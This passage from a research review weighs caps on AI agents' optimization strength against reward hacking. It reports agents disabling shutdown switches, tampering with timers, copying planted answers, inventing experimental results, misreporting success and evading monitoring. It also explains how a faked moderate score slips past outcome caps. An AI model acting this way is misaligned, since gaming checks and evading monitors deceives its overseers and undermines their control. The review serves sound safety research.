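The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown gains ability. In a grid test with an off switch, an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch. An agent with the full penalty left the switch alone and passed the other four tests, while an agent with no penalty failed three of the five. The side goals didn't have to resemble what the designers cared about, and five random ones were enough in one of the tests. Turner and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between goals, since breaking things makes nearly every goal harder to reach.

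A simpler version, which learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead, disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. At that strength, it never completed its task in the tests that ended when it reached a goal.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which living patterns grow, spread and die. The agent earns points for building or removing some patterns, and damage to other patterns counts as a side effect. A single side goal, learned from random exploration, was enough to reduce the damage on every task.

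| Task | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent | Reward compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more fragile ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

As λ rose further, the agent became more cautious and finally stopped moving. Researchers therefore have to find a useful value of λ by experiment, much as they do with a KL penalty.

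Arbital also warns that a low-impact agent may try as hard as it can to reduce its measured impact. It could then exploit any flaw in the impact measure, just as it could exploit a flaw in the original goal. Arbital recommends combining low impact with mild optimization, so that the agent gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it further.

### An impact penalty for language-model agents

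Nobody can calculate how well a language-model agent could pursue every side goal after each command. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces those calculations with scores from other models. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, one using few turns, one using a moderate number and one using many. For about half the problems, the researchers secretly arranged for the most thorough patch to contain a security flaw. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored how suspicious each patch looked, using ten calls per patch.

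The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from the scores for the quickest patch, which serves as the safe baseline. The software picks the patch with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × penalty

and adjusts λ as it goes. After each task, λ changes by 0.3 × (harm − target), where harm is 1 if the chosen patch was flawed and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5%, one flawed patch raises λ by 0.285, and it takes 19 harmless ones to bring it back down.

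| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rate stayed close to most of the targets, but with the 5% target the agent could no longer solve most of the additional problems that it solved without a penalty. The tradeoff was better in a text adventure with moral choices, where a 15% target reduced avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

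The method learns from harm that has already happened. When nothing goes wrong, λ falls and riskier patches get through, so a 5% target tends to produce about 5% harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the method can tolerate late reports of harm, but a delay of 30 tasks could raise the guaranteed limit over the first 300 tasks by as much as 10 percentage points. They consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. If an agent deletes a company's only database, the controller learns of the harm too late to prevent it.

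### Measuring influence without a goal

All these designs need either a goal to rank outcomes by or a baseline to protect. Empowerment needs neither. It measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens later, and Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate it from the text that agents read and write. For a situation s, an action a and a randomly chosen later situation s*, the measure is the average of

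log [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)]

which is how much better you can predict the later situation if you know what the agent has just done. If an agent is equally likely to go left or right, and the two lead to different places for good, its action carries one bit.

Existing methods treat different descriptions of the same situation, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", as different situations. Song and colleagues train a network to give similar descriptions similar codes, then estimate the prediction gain from those codes. In simple text games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. An agent walled in by fixed boxes had little empowerment, one with an open path had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. Empowerment also correlated strongly with success at assigned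 tasks, including web browsing and tool use, and the actions that scored highest often came at pivotal moments.

An overseer could use such a score to find moments in a long run to examine more closely, such as when an agent obtains a password. But the score tracks general ability, so capping it at a low level would make the agent much less useful. The score is also zero for an agent that always does the same thing in a given situation, because knowing its action then adds nothing to the prediction. An agent that tampers with the timer in every run would therefore score lower than one that tampers in half of them.

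Earlier work on impact had rejected empowerment as a penalty. Turner and colleagues objected in 2019 that it depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent can destroy one possibility and create another without changing its total empowerment. For example, replacing the sushi with a vase might leave empowerment the same.

### When the outcome is only a prediction

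When an agent changes software, people can often inspect or test the result on a copy before anyone uses it. They can't do this for an email, a payment or a change to a running power grid, so an outcome cap there has to rely on a forecast.

An agent that searches through many options will tend to find the errors in its forecasts. In one task from the robot experiment by Khattar and colleagues, a robot had to put a frying pan in its place, using a simulation to score candidate movements. The simulation had objects in the wrong positions. Going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, but their real score fell from slightly above zero to slightly below. The robot almost never succeeded, but with an accurate simulation it succeeded every time.

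Choosing more randomly among the high-scoring movements helped, as quantilizer theory would suggest. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, safe completions rose from 48.7% to 53.0% and violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. The improvement was smaller when the simulation got positions wrong. No single amount of randomness worked best for every kind of error.

Randomness can't remove harmful options that the forecast has already approved. Wachi and colleagues separate the share of approved answers that are harmful, κ, from the increase that selection adds. They prove that a selection rule whose chi-squared divergence from the approved answers is χ² chooses a harmful one with a probability of at most

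κ + √(χ² · κ(1 − κ))

If 1% of approved answers are harmful and χ² is 1, the limit is about 11%. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has the same divergence but guarantees a limit of 2%, because no answer can become more than twice as likely. Neither limit goes below the original 1%, which only a better filter can reduce.

It is also unclear where to set the cap. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can compute in advance where a proxy turns harmful, and their argument applies to outcomes as much as to training. They add that restrictions on an agent's autonomy block some high-scoring courses of action, so strong optimization favours resisting the restrictions. An agent trained for high scores under an outcome cap could learn to make its outcomes look smaller.

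### Harm that looks ordinary

An agent can get past a cap on extreme results by faking a moderate one. In the timer example, suppose the agent alters the timer to show a speed-up that an honest patch could achieve, instead of an impossibly fast one. Its patch now ties with the honest patches when ranked by timer score, so it counts as about 3.3 bits, well below the 5-bit cap. If the cap rejects suspiciously good scores, faking a moderate score becomes the best way left to cheat.

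An overseer could judge the whole state of the computer, not just the timer reading, so the altered timer would be part of the outcome. But somebody would have to decide that changes to the timer matter, and a general cap is meant to catch problems that nobody thought to list.

Impact measures avoid such lists, but they may also miss this case. The SafeLife paper notes that AUP penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly. Editing one line of a timer is easy to reverse and hardly affects the agent's ability to do anything else. AUP is good at discouraging an agent from breaking things or escaping shutdown, but cheating on a score often involves neither.

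Early results can also look better than they are. In the power-grid example, outages fall at first, and the outcome becomes extreme only when the blackout happens.

### Results that ought to be extraordinary

People use capable agents partly because they want unusual results. A proof that mathematicians have failed to find for decades is extremely improbable by default, as is a cure for a disease. If a base model would find a particular proof once in a billion attempts, the proof counts as about 30 bits, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would find it at most once in 100 million. Arbital raises a similar concern about the long run. If good futures are improbable given how things stand, a quantilizer would aim to fall short of them, and many impact measures would count them as high impact.

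Splitting the work into steps would get around this. Ten successive choices, each with q = 0.1, can make a result up to ten billion times as likely. But the same compounding let the agent assemble a harmful plan from three innocent steps. The quantilizer's guarantee applies the same limit to every outcome, so a limit loose enough to allow a very unlikely proof also allows an equally unlikely accident.

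One reply is to limit impact only where it matters. MIRI describes a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, in which the designers specify a domain where the agent must have low impact. An agent looking for a proof could write any mathematics, while the cap would cover its messages, its spending and the files it changed outside its own folder.

This suits mathematics well because software can check whether a formal proof is correct, however the agent found it and however improbable it is. It suits a new drug less well because the benefits and dangers both arise in the patient's body and take years to appear. A request such as "improve this codebase" falls in between. Tests can check part of the result, but the agent could damage the same files it has to change.

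## Does any single measure track the danger?

Suppose an overseer reads all six quantities for four hypothetical runs of the timer task. In the first run, the software draws ten patches from the base model and keeps the one with the best timer score. In the second, it draws a single patch from the stronger model. Each of these patches uses 2,000 reasoning tokens. The third and fourth runs come from agents that always do the same thing. The third run uses 100,000 tokens and 60 steps on an honest redesign, during which the agent times four versions. In the fourth, the agent edits the timer after 300 tokens.

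The table gives each reading and its rank, with the highest first. The top row is the one the others ought to match.

| | Ten base-model patches | One stronger-model patch | Honest redesign | Timer edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 1% (3rd) | 10% (2nd) | 0% (4th) | 100% (1st) |
| Reasoning tokens | 20,000 (2nd) | 2,000 (3rd) | 100,000 (1st) | 300 (4th) |
| Candidates | 10 (1st) | 1 (joint 3rd) | 4 (2nd) | 1 (joint 3rd) |
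| Distance from the base model, in nats | 0.9 (4th) | 1.2 (3rd) | 2.3 (2nd) | 6.9 (1st) |
| Steps | 10 (2nd) | 1 (joint 3rd) | 60 (1st) | 1 (joint 3rd) |
| Planning horizon, in steps | 1 (joint 2nd) | 1 (joint 2nd) | 60 (1st) | 1 (joint 2nd) |
| Outcome extremity, in bits | 2.2 (4th) | 3.0 (3rd) | 3.3 (2nd) | 10.0 (1st) |

Distance here measures how much the kinds of patch each agent produces differ from the base model's. Outcome extremity is the average number of bits, with the base model as the default. The planning horizons are assumptions, since nobody can read them from a running agent.

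Reasoning tokens rank the runs in reverse order of danger, so a token cap low enough to stop the timer edit would also stop the other three. Counts of steps and candidates track danger little better. An exploit that took 200,000 tokens to find would change this result, but quick exploits do occur in practice. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the agent had to extract records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers next to the task and copied them in two calls.

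Distance and outcome extremity both rank the timer edit highest. A cap of 5 nats on distance or 5 bits on outcome extremity would correctly block that edit and allow the honest redesign. If the stronger model's single patch tampers with the timer, it scores 10 bits and the outcome cap blocks it. The distance cap still allows it, because the 1.2 nats measures the model's general behaviour and doesn't change with what this patch does.

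Both successes depend on choices that could easily have been different. If the overseer adds up the distance token by token, at 0.01 nats per token, the redesign comes to 1,000 nats and ranks far above the timer edit. If the stronger model is the base, the timer edit comes to only 2.3 nats and 3.3 bits, so both caps allow it. If the redesign is good enough to match the faked timer reading, it scores about 10 bits, and the outcome cap blocks it even though it is the best honest result of the four.

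### Scores on the five tests

The next table grades each measure on the five tests for a usable cap. The grades are judgements, and some are close calls.

| Measure | More of it means more harm | Same meaning across models and tasks | Reading comes before the damage | Hard to get around | Leaves room for useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Candidates searched | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
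| Distance from a base model | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Steps and time | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Planning horizon | Partly | Unknown | No | Unknown | Partly |
| Outcome extremity | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

No single measure clearly tracks harm, though the number of candidates and distance both do so partly. Choosing among N candidates can make a harmful answer at most N times as likely, but N doesn't show how likely that answer was to begin with. Distance reflects large changes in behaviour but hardly increases when a rare exploit becomes fifty times as common.

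Measures that do well on the timing test tend to do worse on the harm test. Software can count tokens, steps and candidates before the agent's next action, but these counts measure a run's inputs rather than its outcome. Outcome extremity is closer to the harm, but an overseer can measure it in time only by trying the result on a copy of the system or by trusting a forecast.

### What predicts reward hacking

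Features of the task and its surroundings have had more consistent effects than the quantities in the table. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. While playing, the agent can browse a small set of files. One file may contain the answer, or the game's source code may contain a bug. In two-player games, the agent may be able to read its opponent's instructions or insert new ones. The researchers know where each opportunity is, so software can record when an agent uses it.

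In one experiment, five models played three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, ten times at each level. Most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. To make Wordle harder, the researchers cut the number of guesses from six to two, but reading files never counted as a guess. This amounts to a step limit on honest play but not on the exploit, and tightening it gave agents more reason to cheat.

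By contrast, cheating fell each time the researchers made the exploit harder. They tested six levels, from telling the agent where the file with the Wordle answer was to encrypting that file among decoy folders. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. Opening a file that the prompt points to is not clearly cheating, though, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open files out of curiosity.

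Memory also mattered. Three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games and could remember the earlier games in a series. They often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they nearly always used it again. An agent with memory needs to find an exploit only once, so a cap that makes an exploit too hard to find in one game may do nothing in the next.

Forbidding hacks reduced cheating in all five models but did not eliminate it. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when threatened. Across all 21 games, average hack rates for 12 models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But a model's rate on one kind of exploit did not reliably predict its rate on others. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but used a hidden solution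 in only 10%.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also reports that all 13 models cheated more on harder tasks. These tasks had the same exploits available as the standard ones, but the honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks cheated in 1–2% of runs on the harder ones. The harder tasks also had tighter time and memory limits, which may account for part of the increase. In one run with a 15-minute limit, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented the results of a machine-learning experiment and cited the time constraints in its reasoning.

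Program length seems to matter as well as difficulty. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found that the worst tenth of gaps between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and deliberate exploits were rare.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used small grid puzzles in which the agent can see one score, while a second, hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In a boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles but is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini often stepped back and forth over one tile instead. Its hidden score was 12.7 at medium effort and 21.2 at high effort, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4, about the maximum. Raising the token limit of a related Qwen model to 16,000 left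 its hidden score at about −10, but adding one sentence telling it to complete laps raised the score from −9 to 22.

### The figures in MIRI's review

Rogero's September 2026 review for MIRI collects many figures on reward hacking. MIRI argues for strict limits on AI, so readers might expect it to choose the most alarming cases. The figures below match their original sources, but some need qualifying.

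The review repeats METR's rates for o3 under different prompts, which count plans to cheat, not completed exploits. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and highest, at 95%, when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference is only three runs, which is weak evidence that such requests backfire. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also found that instructions had little effect. It gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

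The review also reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on a set of real programming problems came from looking up the known fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding company Cursor got this figure. A second model read 731 runs at maximum effort and judged whether the agent had retrieved the answer, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's own history. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

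Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the original 87 points, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14. The model could apparently have solved, by itself, about three quarters of the problems where it retrieved fixes. So agents sometimes cheat even when they aren't stuck. They may cheat simply because it is easier than honest work, which would also explain why cheating increases when tasks are harder or exploits are easier.

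Agents misbehave much less often in ordinary use than in tests designed to tempt them. Rogero puts severe cases at nearly 2% of real coding sessions. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 sessions and found that agents misrepresented success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%.

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. In Cursor's tests, newer Claude models gained more from open access than older ones did, but newer GPT models did not. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, but METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. If capability predicts cheating this inconsistently, a measure of optimization strength is unlikely to predict it well on its own.

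### Three views of a cap

A crude resource cap can be worth having even if it doesn't track the danger. Operators can enforce it in software without understanding the task or trusting the model, and an auditor can check the logs. The cap also limits how much an agent can do before someone reviews its work. Rogero says that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months, and that the company noticed only when the system crashed. A shared daily allowance wouldn't have prevented the first exploit, but it might have led someone to investigate sooner.

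A cap can change what the agent does within it, which weakens this view. The Wordle result suggests that a tight limit on honest work makes cheating more attractive when the limit doesn't cover the exploit. The "Goldilocks" theorem doesn't resolve this problem because it doesn't show how to find the right limit.

Another view is that developers should combine several caps, so that an agent still faces others if it gets around one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives some support for layered defences, though its defences weren't caps on strength. On their own, stricter checking reduced exploits by 41.5% and restricting the agent's file access reduced them by 36.9%. If these two worked independently, together they would remove about 63%. All the benchmark's defences combined removed 87.7%, which suggests that they blocked different routes.

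A third view is that strength is the wrong target, because harm depends on the agent's goal, what it can reach and whether people can undo what it does. The combined defences reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. No cap on effort has been shown to do nearly as well.

Limiting an agent's access requires knowing which routes to block. When OpenAI discovered the exploited system, it withdrew the models' administrator access and patched the flaws. According to Rogero, within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Stronger agents are better at finding such routes, so strength still affects whether limits on access will work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* predicts diminishing returns from its defences as models improve.

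Better checks don't always help either. Zhao and colleagues gave agents additional visible tests that combined several features. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 points on a compiler task. Some jobs also need the access that makes cheating possible. For example, a programmer's assistant is less useful if it can't read the project's history or search the web.

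The third view has the best experimental support so far, but the experiments mostly cover exploits that researchers already knew how to recognize, while a cap on optimization strength is meant to guard against exploits they don't yet know how to recognize.

### What happens when developers join caps

Suppose a developer sets five caps on the timer task: 30,000 tokens, ten uses of the timer, 20 steps, 5 nats of distance from the base model and 5 bits of outcome extremity. The ten base-model patches stay within all five. The timer edit exceeds the caps on distance and outcome extremity. The honest redesign exceeds the caps on tokens and steps, so the developer rejects the only run that was certain to be both safe and useful.

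These caps close some gaps. A script that tries 1,000 patches in one turn stays within the limits on tokens and steps but hits the limit on timer uses, as long as the agent can't alter the log. A shared allowance covers helper agents, and the outcome cap covers answers the agent gets from outside the system.

A quick, ordinary-looking exploit can still pass all five. Suppose the stronger model is the base, and the agent alters the timer to show a moderate speed-up. The exploit uses 300 tokens, one step and one reading of the timer, so it stays within the caps on tokens, steps and candidates. The agent is only 2.3 nats from its base, because the base model already tampers fairly often. The result scores only half a bit, because 70% of the stronger model's patches do at least as well.

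The benefit of combining caps depends largely on whether they miss the same exploits. Suppose each of five caps stops half of all exploits. Only about 3% get past all five if each exploit has a separate 50% chance of getting past each cap, but half still succeed if the same quick exploits get past every cap. In either case, if each cap interrupts 5% of honest jobs, the five together can interrupt up to 25%.

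Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible score in the boat race. Their training settings limited each attempt to 50 steps and each response to 2,048 tokens, and included a small KL penalty, though these were ordinary settings and not safety caps. All four sizes learned to step back and forth over one tile, which the 50-step limit couldn't have prevented because the trick takes only two steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the visible score rose from about −24 to 22 and the hidden score from about −23 to 0. Training therefore improved the behaviour people wanted, but the visible score rose twice as much as the hidden score.

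Cursor's study gives an idea of what is lost by limiting effort. Cursor ran Claude Opus 4.8 at five effort levels on a second set of programming problems, both with open access to known fixes and with most of that access blocked.

| Effort | Solved with open access | Solved with blocked access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 points |
| Medium | 81.9% | 77.8% | 4.0 points |
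| High | 83.1% | 79.3% | 3.8 points |
| Extra high | 88.9% | 80.7% | 8.2 points |
| Maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |

The difference is roughly how much the model gained by looking up answers. Reducing effort from maximum to high cut that gain by more than half and lowered honest success by fewer than 3 points. Reducing it to low lowered honest success by nearly 8 points, and the gain from looking up answers was larger than at high effort. A moderate limit on effort may therefore have been worthwhile here and a tight one wasteful, but blocking access removed most of the gain at every effort level. How much a limit reduces performance also depends on the model, as the 20-step limit in *CLASHarness* showed.

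### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could compare these measures directly by changing one quantity at a time on the same tasks and models. Existing studies do parts of this. Epoch AI describes CursorBench, which tests each model at several effort levels and records its cost, tokens, steps and correctness, but not harm. Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of the tasks and of the exploits, but not the agent's budget.

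Each task would need three versions: one with no known exploit, one with an exploit that takes less work than the honest solution, and one with an exploit that takes more. The models should include at least one pair from before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers would start with generous limits on tokens, candidates, distance, steps and outcome, then tighten them one at a time. They would then tighten several together, and repeat the main comparisons with the agent's access restricted. An effort setting couldn't replace these separate limits, because it changes reasoning and tool use at the same time. Testing different planning horizons would require separately trained models.

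For every run, evaluators would record whether the agent did the real job, whether it used an exploit, how much damage it did to a copy of the system, whether people could undo it, and whether the cap took effect first. Success and harm need separate scores. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

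Automatic detection works for planted exploits, but agents also find others on their own. Shetty and Jain (2025) faced this problem in a benchmark much like the timer task, where agents must speed up real programs and some fake the improvement. Their detector gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's patch and the agent's patch, and takes a majority vote over several judgements. People would still have to check some of the runs that look safe. For example, in a shutdown test by Çağatan and Zhao, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the tile that can shut it down for an item to collect.

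The experiment would cost roughly $80,000 to $830,000 per model, based on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*'s cost of $5 to $50 a run. Agents cheated in an average of 6.5% of runs on that benchmark before its defences were added. At that rate, researchers would need about 690 runs per setting for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a cap that halves cheating, and more than 16,000 runs to test six quantities at four levels each. About 46 runs per setting would be enough with tasks as tempting as those in *BAITBENCH*, but agents cheat on those tasks far more often than they seem to in ordinary work.

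The tasks with quick exploits would be the most informative. If tightening a cap reduces cheating on those tasks faster than it reduces honest success, the cap is useful even where the argument for it is weakest. If cheating stays the same or rises, as it did when Wordle players had fewer guesses, the cap mainly stops honest work. Comparing which exploits get past each cap would also show whether combining caps adds protection or just interrupts more jobs.
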